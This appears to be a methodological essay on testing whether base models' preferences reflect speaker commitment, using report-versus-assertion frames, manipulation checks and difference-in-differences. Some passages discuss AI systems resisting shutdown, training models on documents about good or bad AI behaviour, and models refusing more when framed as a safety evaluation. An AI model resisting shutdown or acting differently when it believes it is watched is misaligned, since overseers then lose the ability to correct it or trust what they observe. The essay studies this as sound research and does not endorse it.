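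A verdict is weaker evidence of what the model endorses when it follows an assertive frame. A writer who asserts the slogan and then calls it mistaken contradicts themselves, so a high verdict margin may show only that the model predicts that writers will be consistent. That margin can still serve as a rough upper limit for the margins after reports. An independent judgement on what the baker says has to come from someone else, such as a customer or a reviewer of the baker's memoir.

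*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tests how a framed claim affects a model's estimate of a different statement, without asking about the claim itself. The prompt introduces the claim with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and the model then estimates the probability of the other statement. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang asked models to state these probabilities as numbers. With a base model, a tester could instead score a consequence of the slogan, such as whether the baker refunds a half-eaten cake. This fits Brandom's idea that an assertion entitles others to whatever follows from it, and the consequence is much less likely than the slogan to be a stock phrase.

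### Wordings with more than one use

A writer can use "people often say" to report that a saying is common, to hint that it is wrong, or to support it. The sentence may continue "and thirty years in retail have taught me that they are right", or "but they have never worked on a till". *Parentheticality assertion strength and polarity* explains that naming a source of information can back up a claim, but can also reduce the speaker's responsibility for it. Because the frame has the same words in each case, a shift in the verdict margin shows only which use is more typical in the training text. The tester can remove the ambiguity by adding a few words, such as "people often say, wrongly, that", but then the verdict mostly repeats the judgement already stated in the frame.

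Sometimes the reported clause is the main point and the report is almost an aside. In an example from Roberts (2021), in *Parentheticality and the justification of speech acts*, someone asks where Louise is and gets the reply "Henry thinks that she left early for Majorca." The question was about Louise, and Henry is only the source. *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition* describes how "hear", "believe" and other verbs can be used this way to indicate where a claim came from and how reliable it is. An attributed belief is therefore closer to an assertion when it answers a question about the item than when it answers a question about the neighbour. Testers should keep any preceding question the same across frames, or leave it out.

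Word order also affects whether a sentence asserts a claim or reports it. Koev contrasts "Jill said that the dean flirted with the secretary" with "The dean, Jill said, flirted with the secretary". In the second sentence, the speaker independently asserts that the dean flirted, and "Jill said" adjusts the strength of that assertion. A template such as "In a shop, people often say, the customer is always right" would therefore mix assertion with report. The wording "people often say that the customer is always right" avoids this.

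Verbs of saying also differ in tone. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, used pairs of sentences from Wikipedia in which an editor had replaced a loaded word with a neutral one. In one pair, George W. Bush first "claimed" and then "said" that prosecutors had used the Patriot Act to charge more than 400 suspects. "Claimed" casts doubt on the statement, while "point out" presupposes that it is true. "Say" is the safest of the three for a neutral report. Changing "say" to "claim" should affect a verdict on the statement more than the statement itself, because a reporter who doubts a statement can still report its words accurately.

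An ironic speaker says one thing and means another. A cashier who mutters "the customer is always right" about a man whose dog is licking the bread means roughly the opposite. If the text mentions the dog only after the quotation, that mention can't affect the score. A tester who wants an ironic frame has to put the clue first ("My neighbour rolled her eyes and said"), and one who wants a sincere frame should make sure that nothing before the quotation suggests irony.

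Unreliable narrators are different because they can be fully committed to what they say. Suppose the baker spends a page describing how to cheat customers on weight, then states that the customer is always right. The baker has asserted the slogan, but the reader has good reason to doubt it. Scoring the claim still shows what this baker would say, so it measures named-speaker endorsement, but it is a poor guide to whether the text as a whole supports the slogan.

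### What people say, what they do and what is right

A report of what people say is easy to confuse with a description of what they do, particularly since both can start with "people often". Neither of them settles what people ought to do. The slogan about customers is awkward here because it has the grammar of a description, although managers mostly use it as an instruction. An item about angry customers makes the differences clearer:

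| Type of claim | Text, with scored words in bold |
|---|---|
| What people say | People often say that with an angry customer, shop staff should **give way** / **stand firm** |
| What people do | With an angry customer, shop staff usually **give way** / **stand firm** |
| What is right | With an angry customer, shop staff should **give way** / **stand firm** |

A writer can accept any combination of claims about what staff should do, what they usually do, and what most people say they should do. For example, a writer may believe that staff usually give way and that most people say they should stand firm, yet disagree with most people. The statement about what staff usually do has descriptive content, but its frame is assertion. Comparing it with the statement about what people say would change both the frame and the item, so a tester couldn't tell which change affected the margin.

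The same confusion could easily affect tests of a model's dispositions. A model trained on documents that condemn AI systems for resisting shutdown may favour "AI systems usually resist being switched off" simply because that sentence accurately summarises those documents.

Philosophers disagree about whether normative statements can be assertions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams held that treating a sincere "It is wrong to steal" as a moral assertion means accepting moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. A tester can leave this question open, since someone who says that staff should stand firm has taken a side and can expect to have to defend it. But "I agree" or "I disagree" may suit such a claim better than "true" or "false".

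### What a set of frames should hold constant

A frame comparison is only useful if the frames differ in who is speaking and how committed they are, and in as little else as possible. Each of the six frames for the slogan therefore opens with seven words, followed by the same six words ("in a shop, the customer is") and then the scored words. This controls the frame's length and its distance from the scored words, which matters because a frame's influence may fade as more text follows it. Frames with equal word counts can still differ in token count. The quotation mark alone may add a token, so the tester should check each frame with the model's own tokenizer.

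All six frames are in the present tense. In the past tense, English speakers usually change the verb inside a report ("my neighbour said that the customer was always right") but not inside a quotation, so the words just before the scored ones would differ between the two frames. "People used to say" would also suggest that people no longer say it.

Register, meaning how formal the wording is, should also stay the same across frames. Du and colleagues' examples show how far it can vary while the claim stays the same, from "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" to "London's totally France's capital, duh". Comparing a formal report with a chatty quotation would test formality as much as attribution. Testers should also watch for repeated words. The report and quotation frames use "commonly" and "regularly" instead of "often" because "often" also appears in "often wrong", and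 a model may be more likely to produce a word that has just appeared.

Matching the six frames in length has drawbacks. "On this street" makes the report more local than a bare "people often say", and seven words barely establish a narrator. A tester who wants a more convincing baker has to lengthen all six frames. Even then, "bakery" and "neighbour" have different associations, which is one reason to write several versions of every frame and average over them.

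## Evidence that models respond to the difference between report and assertion

Comparing frames only makes sense if the base model responds to the frame's wording. If "people commonly say that" affects a model no more than other words of the same length, the preference margin will be much the same in every frame, regardless of who in the training text agreed with the item. Several experiments suggest that models respond to such wording, but they mainly used post-trained models, and none compared preference margins after a report with those after an assertion.

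### Small edits that change the continuation

The earliest of these experiments used only models trained to predict text. Patel and Pavlick used 11,735 of their pairs of Wikipedia sentences, in which an editor had changed one to five words to make the wording neutral. They gave both versions of each sentence to four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters), and later to GPT-3 (175 billion), and sampled three continuations per prompt.

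To test whether the edits affected the continuations, they trained one small language model from scratch on the continuations of the original sentences and another on the continuations of the neutral versions. They then measured each model's perplexity on both sets of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. With the continuations from GPT-3, the model trained on the original set had a perplexity of 29.0 on new text from that set and 33.9 on the neutral set. The model trained on the neutral set had a perplexity of 30.3 on new text from that set and 35.1 on the original set. The gap also appeared at every size of GPT-2, with no clear trend as the models grew.

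So changing a few words affects what a base model writes next. This doesn't show that the model tracks who is committed to a claim, because many of the edits had nothing to do with attribution, and "claimed" and "said" both report a statement. A few edits did turn a report into an assertion. In one, the editor deleted "claims that they" from a sentence about China's losses in a war, so the sentence stated the figure as fact. Patel and Pavlick did not analyse such cases separately. They found that GPT-2 used more hedges, such as "apparently", after the original sentences than after the edited ones, but its use of reporting verbs barely differed.

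### How much a report weakens a claim

Du and colleagues come closer to testing frames with their 19 wordings for false claims. Three of these attribute the claim to another source: "According to Wikipedia", "My professor believes" and "I've heard that". They combined all 19 with 3,458 false claims and tested nine models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each in a base and a post-trained version. For each model, they kept only the facts it got right when the prompt contained no claim.

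Their measure is the context-following rate:

context-following rate = answers that follow the claim / (answers that follow the claim + answers that keep the original fact)

A rate of 0.8 would mean that the model followed the false claim in four out of five of these answers.

Du and colleagues ranked the wordings within each model and tested whether any wording's average rank differed from what random shuffling would produce. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), emotional appeals and appeals to authority ranked significantly higher, and tentative claims ("The capital of France might be London") significantly lower.

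The findings on belief reports such as "My professor believes" are less clear. The caption of the opening figure lists belief reports, alongside tentative claims, as ineffective and formal wording as effective, but the results section mentions neither. Testers should therefore be cautious about citing this experiment as evidence that a belief report weakens a claim. Neither the caption nor the results section singles out "I've heard that", the closest of the 19 wordings to "people often say". That omission doesn't show that hearsay is as persuasive as a plain assertion, because the test compared each wording with a random ranking, not with the plain assertion.

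The result for authority suggests that naming a source can back up a claim. "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London" is a report, and its writer could later disown the claim, yet models followed such wordings more than most others. The choice of source may not fully explain the difference between the authority and belief wordings, since the sample prompts for both include professors, the US presidency and a random guy on the street. If the caption is right about belief reports, part of the difference probably comes from the words "according to" and "believes" themselves.

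The base versions mostly followed the false claims more often than the post-trained ones. The gap was particularly large for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Qwen3-8B went the other way, with a post-trained version that followed claims 10.6% more than its base version. The smallest Llama model was also an exception for the wordings that name a source, where its post-trained version followed the claim much more often. (Two of the three Gemma pairs dropped out of this comparison because they gave too few usable answers.)

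These results only partly support frame comparisons. Base models do take up what a prompt tells them, so a frame can affect their answers. But if a model accepts nearly every claim, however tentative, presenting a claim as a report rather than an assertion can make little difference. The ranking of wordings also averages over base and post-trained versions, so it doesn't show how well base models alone distinguish the wordings.

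Jhang's comparison of "something else you learned" with "someone said that" measures the size of the discount directly. The material came from a dataset in which people had written two sentences about the same scene, one making a certain statement more likely and the other making it less likely. The experiment covered 240 such pairs for two models and 120 for the others, in 15 configurations (a configuration is a model plus a way of running it). None used a base model. The main measure is how far the new sentence moves the model's estimate in the expected direction:

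movement = (probability after the strengthening sentence − probability after the weakening sentence) / 2

The model's estimate before reading either sentence cancels out. When the prompt presented the sentences as learned, the average movement ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The reported wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. Jhang could not establish a reduction in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows seven of the 15 configurations, with the reduction as a share of the movement under the learned wording in the last column.

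| Model | Movement when learned (points) | Reduction when reported (points) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 18.6 | 2.0 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9, not established | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6, not established | −3% |

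Even Qwen2.5-7B, which lost the largest share of all 15, kept nearly two thirds of the movement when the information was only hearsay.

Some single items showed larger effects than these averages. One item concerned two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence was that the players are all 10 years old. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowered its estimate from 95% to 0% when it had supposedly learned this, but raised it to 99% when someone had only said so. The model seems to have dismissed the report because it was absurd in that setting. A model has much less reason to dismiss a report of a common slogan, since people do say it, so the discount on a slogan could well be at the small end of the range.

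The reported wording also made more estimates move in the wrong direction in all seven configurations for which Jhang gives the comparison, including gpt-oss-120b. For example, the share of reversed updates rose from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B and from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang therefore concludes that reporting shifts the direction of the movement rather than only shrinking it. This may be because people who add "someone said" to a claim often imply that they doubt it, or because the model reasons about the act of speaking instead of what the speaker said. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

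The discount was not always the same for strengthening and weakening sentences. In OLMo-2-7B, the strengthening sentences raised the estimate by 14.4 points when learned and only 4.7 when reported, while the weakening sentences lowered it by about 26 points either way. In GPT-6.1 Sol, the discount was mostly on the weakening sentences, whose effect shrank from 24.7 points when learned to 16.5 when reported. Jhang noticed this asymmetry only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, a tester who frames only one side of a question could find a large effect or none in the same model, depending on the side chosen.

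These numbers are hard to apply to preference margins, partly because "Here is something else you learned" implies that the information is true, much as "know" does. Its contrast with "someone said that" is therefore wider than the contrast between a plain assertion and a report, so models may discount reports relative to plain assertions less than the table suggests.

The probabilities that the models stated are also coarse and noisy. When Jhang put the same question to the two locally run models twice, their answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. Between 16% and 29% of the learned sentences didn't change the models' estimates. A log probability doesn't depend on which answer the model samples, and it can register a change too small to alter a round number. A preference margin might therefore detect weaker frame effects, but nobody has shown that it would follow the same pattern.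 Jhang describes work by Imran and colleagues that read such probabilities from the tokens of base models and found more coherent updating in larger ones. Jhang found no earlier study that compared the same information in these two wordings.

### Mentioning, asserting and reciting

A report of a claim also mentions it, and the mention alone may make a model more likely to repeat it. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) separated the effect of mentioning an answer from the effect of asserting it. They put multiple-choice questions in six African languages to seven open-weight models and kept the 1,415 cases in which the model's first answer was right. A follow-up message in English then named a wrong option. Half of these messages only suggested it ("Candidate answer") and half asserted it ("Correct answer"). Half of each kind also told the model to check the question for itself.

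| How often models chose the wrong option | No instruction to check | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| Message suggests the option | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Message asserts the option | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Since all four messages name the same option, mentioning it can't explain the differences between the rows. Asserting the option rather than suggesting it added 30.4 points on average. The instruction to check had a strong effect on a suggestion but a weak one on an assertion, so it doubled the gap between them, from about 20 points to 40. A tester who adds such an instruction as a precaution would also change the effect of the frame.

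One of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B, was a base model. Assertion added 45.0 points to its rate of choosing the wrong option, which is the most direct evidence here that a base model treats an asserted answer differently from a suggested one. The increase was only 12.6 points in the post-trained version of the same model, but the comparison is rough because Awuni and colleagues gave the base model a plain transcript and the post-trained model a chat format. The base model also got only 24% to 39% of the questions right, depending on the language, when guessing would give about 25%. Many of its correct first answers were probably lucky guesses, which an assertion could easily displace. Across all seven models, the average effect ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points, depending on which of three sets of wordings was used.

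In another part of the study, the models received three follow-up messages in a row, written in the African languages themselves. The figures below show how often a model chose the wrong option at least once.

| Follow-up messages | Chose the wrong option at least once |
|---|---|
| Repeat the question without naming an option | 14.5% |
| Name the option but say not to rely on it | 27.6% |
| Say that a previous answer suggested it, and ask the model to verify | 38.6% |
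| Present it as correct | 67.8% |

Naming an option nearly doubled the rate even when the message told the model to disregard that option. We should therefore not expect the margin after "people commonly say that" to fall as low as it would if the prompt had never mentioned the claim.

Zheng and colleagues used their example of Robin and the worksheet to test whether models' answers change when a speaker is only reading a claim aloud. They asked 12 models, none of them a base model, whether it makes sense for Robin to say, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." When Robin was reading the first half of the sentence from the worksheet, the share of yes answers rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not.

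The classroom story might have made models more tolerant of anything Robin said, so the study included two controls. One was an ordinary sentence, "The side gate is closed, but that's okay." The other was an equally odd remark that Robin was not reading from the worksheet, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." With reasoning, the story raised acceptance of the ordinary sentence by 6 points and lowered acceptance of the odd remark by 4. Without reasoning, it raised acceptance by 15 and 10 points, respectively. Most of the effect therefore depended on Robin reading those particular words.

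However, sentences of this form are a famous philosophical puzzle called Moore's paradox, which was clearly in the models' training data. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models which sentences Robin would say in each of 12 situations, and separately which situations Robin might be in after saying each sentence. The two sets of answers often conflicted. With reasoning, each model family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which its own earlier answers implied that Robin would not say the odd sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Evidently, a model can respond correctly to a frame in a textbook example and still fail to track the speaker consistently elsewhere.

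### What is right and what people will do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared models' answers to two questions: whether it is right for a witness to report a crime to the authorities, and whether people do report it. The 1,296 prompts varied the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness was to the culprit, from a stranger to a family member. Six post-trained models answered yes to the first question more than 90% of the time on average, and yes to the second only about half the time. In one case, where the witness's best friend was burgling a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend would be right, but that loyalty would keep people from doing it.

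These models clearly distinguish what is right from what is usual. But the two questions have different content, so the gap between the answers is not an effect of framing. The study didn't test base models, but it found that the choice between two kinds of post-training affected the gap in the OLMo family, so a tester can't assume that a base model would show the same gap.

### Why a small frame shift is ambiguous

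Overall, models seem to discount reports only in part, so a small drop in the verdict margin when an assertion becomes a report doesn't show that the preference comes from familiar wording and hardly depends on whether anyone endorses the claim. Suppose a base model's margin for the slogan about customers is 2.0 after a writer asserts it and 1.7 after "people commonly say that" (invented figures). This is a drop of 15%, and Jhang's models typically lost between 5% and 37% of a claim's effect when it became hearsay. A 15% drop could be the most this frame ever produces, even for a claim with no familiar wording.

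Those percentages come from stated probabilities in post-trained models, so they can't serve as a standard for base models. The tester needs to find out how strongly the report frame affects the model under test.

### A manipulation check

In psychology, a manipulation check tests whether an experimental change had its intended immediate effect. If an experimenter tries to make people anxious and then measures their memory, the check tests whether they became anxious. For frames, it tests whether the model relies less on a claim when the text only reports it than when the text asserts it.

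Invented local facts are good material because no stock phrase favours either side. The plain assertion could read "There is a bakery on this street. On Tuesdays, the bakery is shut." The report could read "On this street, people commonly say that on Tuesdays, the bakery is shut." Both continue with "One Tuesday, a visitor found the door", and the tester scores **locked** against **unlocked**. The tester then repeats this with "open" in place of "shut" and calculates how much the claim affects the ending:

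uptake = (margin after "shut" − margin after "open") / 2

This has the same form as Jhang's measure. If the model favours "locked" whatever the text claims, perhaps because stories contain many locked doors, that preference cancels out. The figures in the table are invented, and a positive margin means the model favours "locked".

| Frame | Margin after "shut" | Margin after "open" | Uptake | Share of the uptake after assertion |
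|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 2.6 | −1.4 | 2.0 | 100% |
| "people commonly say that" | 2.1 | −1.1 | 1.6 | 80% |
| "people wrongly say that" | −0.8 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −50% |

The frame in the last row is blunt enough that any model sensitive to frames should respond to it. If uptake had stayed near 2.0, comparing subtler frames in this model would be pointless. In this example the model passes, but an ordinary report still removes only a fifth of the uptake. The 15% drop in the margin for the slogan would therefore be close to the frame's normal effect, and would not be evidence that the preference comes from familiar wording. If the report had instead removed 80% of the uptake from invented facts and only 15% of the margin for the slogan, the tester would have good reason to suspect that something other than commitment was keeping the margin high.

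The check also needs a control like Robin's unread remark. The tester can add a sentence that the writer asserts directly in both versions, such as one giving the post office's opening hours, and score a consequence of that sentence too. The report frame should not change the control's uptake. If uptake falls for both the reported claim and the control, the frame may be making the model treat the whole passage as unreliable.

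Uptake depends on text that follows the claim, so it suits designs that score a verdict or a consequence. A design that scores the words of the claim itself needs a different check. Superstitions could work, since many people repeat them but few reference books assert them. After "people commonly say that breaking a mirror brings", the margin of **bad luck** over **no harm** should be higher than when the writer of a home repair manual makes the same statement. If the two margins are about equal, the model is probably completing the familiar phrase regardless of the frame.

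Measuring this difference takes more than a handful of items. In Jhang's experiment, the locally run Qwen3-8B moved 2.0 points less with reported wording than with asserted wording over 240 pairs (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6). On half of those pairs, the interval ran from −0.6 to 3.9, which is compatible with no effect. Jhang also decided before the main runs that an effect under 5 points would be too small to matter much. A tester can set a similar threshold before looking at the test items.

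The check should resemble the real test in topic, length and sentence type. The tester should run it on every model and checkpoint in the comparison, because the models in these experiments differed so much. If the test items are about what people ought to do, some of the check items should be too. For instance, a narrator might either assert that apprentices should taste the dough or only report the claim, and the scored endings could have the narrator hand the new apprentice a spoon or a broom.

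If the report is too weak, the tester can strengthen it by replacing "say" with "claim", or by naming a source with an obvious motive, such as a rival baker. But this wording already suggests that the slogan is doubtful, so a large shift shows that the model can follow a correction, not how the usual speakers in its training text regard the slogan.

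## Comparing preference shifts across frames

A manipulation check shows how strongly a frame affects a model, but not how much of the shift on a test item comes from a speaker's commitment, because a frame changes the words before every item, including items on which nobody takes a stand. The tester therefore measures the shift on the items of interest and subtracts the shift on unrelated items. Economists call this calculation difference in differences and have worked out in some detail when it fails.

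### The calculation in economics

Imagine that one state raises its minimum wage and a neighbouring state does not. The table gives invented figures for average hourly pay.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that raised the minimum | $20 | $22 | $2 |
| Neighbouring state | $10 | $11 | $1 |

Pay might have risen without the law, so the $2 rise doesn't measure the law's effect. The neighbouring state provides an estimate of the rise without the law, $1. Subtracting that from $2 gives an estimated effect of $1.

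In the economists' terms, pay is the outcome and the law is the treatment. The state with the new law is the treated group, and its neighbour is the comparison group. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, write the calculation with μ for an average outcome. The first subscript is the group (1 for treated) and the second is the period (1 for after):

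effect = (μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) − (μ₀₁ − μ₀₀)

This equals the average effect on the treated group only under two assumptions. Parallel trends means that without the law, average pay would have changed by the same amount in both states. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe how pay in the first state would have changed without the law. No anticipation means that the law had no effect before it began, as it would have if employers had raised pay early.

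Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, applied the method to language models to measure how much training on a passage improves a model's prediction of it. Models get better at predicting all text as they train, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect. Lesci and colleagues therefore took the rise in a passage's log probability from the checkpoint just before the model trained on it to a later checkpoint, and subtracted the rise for passages held out of training. In the Pythia family, they found stronger and more persistent memorisation in larger models. The parallel trends assumption is quite plausible here, because which passages a model trains on at each step is normally random.

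### Test pairs and control pairs

For frames, the treated group is a set of test pairs, which are minimal pairs on the question under study, such as "always right" against "often wrong". The comparison group is a set of control pairs, which are minimal pairs with no bearing on that question. Let m(i, f) be the preference margin of pair i in frame f. The frame shift of a pair is its margin in an assertive frame minus its margin in a descriptive one, and the estimate is:

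D = mean over test pairs of [m(i, assertive) − m(i, descriptive)] − mean over control pairs of [m(i, assertive) − m(i, descriptive)]

In this invented example, the test pairs have the same two margins as the slogan in the previous section.

| | Assertive frame | Descriptive frame | Frame shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Control pairs | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| D | | | 0.2 |

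A margin is the logarithm of the odds between two completions. A D of 0.2 therefore means that moving from report to assertion multiplies the odds of the preferred side by a factor about 1.22 times as large for test pairs as for control pairs.

The margin is a difference between two completions, so it removes whatever they share. Hu and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a grammatical minimal pair were strongly correlated, but less so as the sentences diverged in meaning. Margins between opposed opinions are therefore probably noisier than those within minimal pairs.

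The frames correspond to the two periods, with the descriptive frame as "before". The treatment is the commitment that the assertive frame attributes to a speaker, which should matter for the test pairs but not for the controls. It can't be the assertive frame itself, because both sets of pairs go through both frames. The tester can run the prompts in any order, since the model's weights don't change between them. The no-anticipation assumption still has a counterpart, which is that the descriptive frame contains no commitment. This is often false, because reporting a claim often implies partial commitment to it, and D will then understate the role of commitment.

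The comparison assumes that, without endorsement, test and control pairs would shift by the same average amount. This is an identifying assumption, meaning that it lets a measured quantity stand in for an effect that nobody can observe. Measurements on the test pairs can't prove this, so the tester has to make it plausible by choosing the scale and control pairs carefully.

### Comparing a retrained model with its baseline

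Another version of the design suits researchers who have altered a model's training text. The second difference is then between the altered model and its baseline, over the same test pairs:

D = mean over test pairs of [frame shift in the altered model] − mean over test pairs of [frame shift in the baseline model]

As an invented example, suppose a model is trained on many documents about AI systems that accept being switched off. Its margin for "I would accept being switched off" is 2.0 when an AI narrator asserts it and 1.6 when people only say this about AI systems. In the baseline, the margins are 1.0 and 0.8. The gap between frames is 0.4 after training and 0.2 in the baseline, so D is 0.2.

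The tester gives each item to both models, so the effects of its length and odd wording cancel out if they change the frame shift equally in both. The identifying assumption is that the two models would have shown the same frame shift if the new documents had not led the altered model to expect any speaker to endorse the statement. If the altered model might respond differently to frames in general, the tester can calculate D with control pairs in each model and subtract one result from the other.

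Tice and colleagues trained four models that would suit this version well. Each has 6.9 billion parameters, and they differ only in what their training text said about AI. For one model, documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 1% of that text. Given a choice between a good and a bad action, this model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the unaltered base model. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the change extended beyond the scenarios in the documents. However, the main test measured only what the model predicts an AI assistant will do, so it can't show whether the shift would be smaller in a report about AI systems.

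Tice and colleagues released these models, so other researchers can test them with the missing frames. The suite also includes a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems, with nearly the same number of documents per question (2,780 on average, against 2,815). It would make a useful second baseline, since its training covered the same scenarios about equally often. But each model comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between any two could be due to chance.

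### What each explanation predicts

A simple model of the margin shows where the predictions come from:

m(i, f) = wᵢ + c_f × eᵢ + u_f

The term wᵢ is the advantage that item i gets from familiar wording, and u_f is what frame f does to any pair. The term eᵢ is how strongly the relevant speakers favour the item when they commit themselves, and c_f is how far the frame brings that commitment in, from 0 to 1. If e is zero for the control pairs, then w and u cancel out:

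D = (c_assertive − c_descriptive) × mean of e over the test pairs

If only prevalence matters, e is zero for the test pairs too, and D is near zero. If the speaker's commitment matters and favours the preferred side, D is positive.

Prevalence can also make D negative when the tester scores the words of the claim, because "people commonly say that" may raise a famous slogan's margin above its level in a plain assertion. If the control pairs are equally famous sayings, their margins rise too and D stays near zero. Otherwise, only the test pairs' margins rise in the descriptive frame, and D falls below zero.

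This prediction assumes that familiarity helps a statement about equally in both frames, or helps it more after a reporting phrase such as "people say". Slogans can violate this assumption because people print them on mugs and posters, and use them as headings, without such a phrase. A model that has learned only where the words tend to occur, and nothing about who agrees with them, could give slogans a higher margin in a plain assertion, which would make D positive.

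The endorsement prediction depends on the speaker in the assertive frame. A shop manager may produce a positive D where a cashier produces a negative one. The prediction also requires the descriptive frame to weaken commitment noticeably. If c is 1 in the assertive frame and 0.8 in the descriptive one, as in the previous section's invented manipulation check, D includes only a fifth of e. A substantial endorsement effect of 1.0 would then appear as a D of 0.2. The tester could divide D by 0.2 to recover the effect, but this would also multiply the error by five.

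The people in the report may also be as committed as the writer, particularly to a proverb that most people accept, such as "actions speak louder than words". A model could then favour the proverb equally whether a writer asserts it or people say it, so a D near zero is weak evidence against endorsement.

These predictions don't apply to designs that score a verdict. The verdict "correct" is likely after almost any asserted claim, but after a reported claim it should stay likely mainly when writers accept the claim. Real agreement would shrink the frame shift on the test pairs and so lower D. With verdicts, it is better to compare test and control pairs within the descriptive frame.

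### The closest existing experiments

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full design on base models. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (Tang, 2026), a study of grammar, uses the most similar arithmetic. English speakers can say "Tom didn't buy anything" but not "Tom bought anything". The corresponding Mandarin word is acceptable in more contexts, including after "perhaps". For each context, Tang subtracted the log probability of the sentence with a control phrase ("those things") from that of the same sentence with the target word, then subtracted the same difference for a plain statement. Tang divided each result by the result for negation, which put every context on a common scale where 1 means the word is as acceptable as it is under negation.

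Eleven of the 12 models, including two base models, passed an initial check. In all 11, the Mandarin word scored between 0.42 and 2.33 after words such as "perhaps", "surely" and "apparently", while English "any" scored between −0.26 and 0.15. This kind of double subtraction can therefore show clear context effects in base models' log probabilities, at least for grammar.

For the twelfth model, Qwen3-8B, the Mandarin effect under negation was only 0.47, with an interval that included zero, and dividing by it gave scores as extreme as −6.94. Dividing D by a weak manipulation check can produce similarly distorted scores.

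Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, came closest to the version with two models. They gave 20 requests to the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3, presenting each as part of a safety evaluation, as a live message from a user, or as a standalone request. The base model refused about 26% of the time in both the evaluation and standalone frames. The post-trained model refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation frame and 47.5% in the standalone frame. The gap between these two frames was therefore about 12 percentage points larger for the post-trained model (a difference in differences of 0.48 in log odds, p = 0.050).

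These frames describe the occasion rather than the speaker. The outcomes also depend on another model's judgement of each response, which comparing log probabilities does not require. When Burnat and Davidson switched to a different judge, several of the differences they had found between models were no longer statistically significant.

### How the scale can decide the sign

In the wage example, the law appeared to raise pay by $1. But pay rose by 10% in both states, so the difference in differences in log pay is zero. The law's apparent effect depends on whether we assume that, without it, pay would have grown by the same number of dollars in both states or by the same percentage.

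Preference margins have the same problem, because the logistic function converts them into two-way probabilities unevenly. The figures below are also invented.

| | Assertive frame | Descriptive frame | Frame shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs, log odds | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Control pairs, log odds | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **D in log odds** | | | **+0.2** |
| Test pairs, probability | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.028 |
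| Control pairs, probability | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.071 |
| **D in probability** | | | **−0.043** |

The test pairs shift more than the control pairs in log odds, as the endorsement explanation predicts, but less in probability. The test pairs are already so close to 1 that even a large rise in log odds adds little probability, while the control pairs are near 0.5, where the same rise adds the most. Jhang mentions the extreme case, in which a model that already puts a statement at 100% can't respond to evidence in its favour. Counting how many pairs favour the preferred side would not help either, because pairs at log odds of 3.0 and 2.5 count as wins in both frames.

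Roth and Sant'Anna worked out when the choice of scale is harmless. Parallel trends holds on every scale that preserves order essentially only in the following cases:

- Treatment is as good as randomly assigned.
- Without treatment, the outcomes in each group would not have changed between periods.
- The population is a mixture of units that fit one of these descriptions and units that fit the other.

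According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the econometric literature, most applications probably don't meet these conditions, and random assignment is the most prominent exception.

The invented example fits neither of the pure cases, because a tester can't randomly decide which statements are about customers, and the control margins clearly change between frames. Roth and Sant'Anna also describe a test that rules out the mixture. If parallel trends held on every scale, the whole distribution of margins would change in the same way in both groups. The tester could then add the change among control pairs to the descriptive-frame distribution of the test pairs to get the distribution the test pairs would have had without endorsement. But if the control pairs all move away from 0.3, where there are no test pairs, the calculation gives a negative number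 of test pairs at 0.3, which is impossible.

Real data can fail in the same way. When Roth and Sant'Anna applied the test to US minimum wages between 2007 and 2015, the calculation implied a negative share of people earning about $5 to $7 an hour. For 2010 to 2015, they found no such violation.

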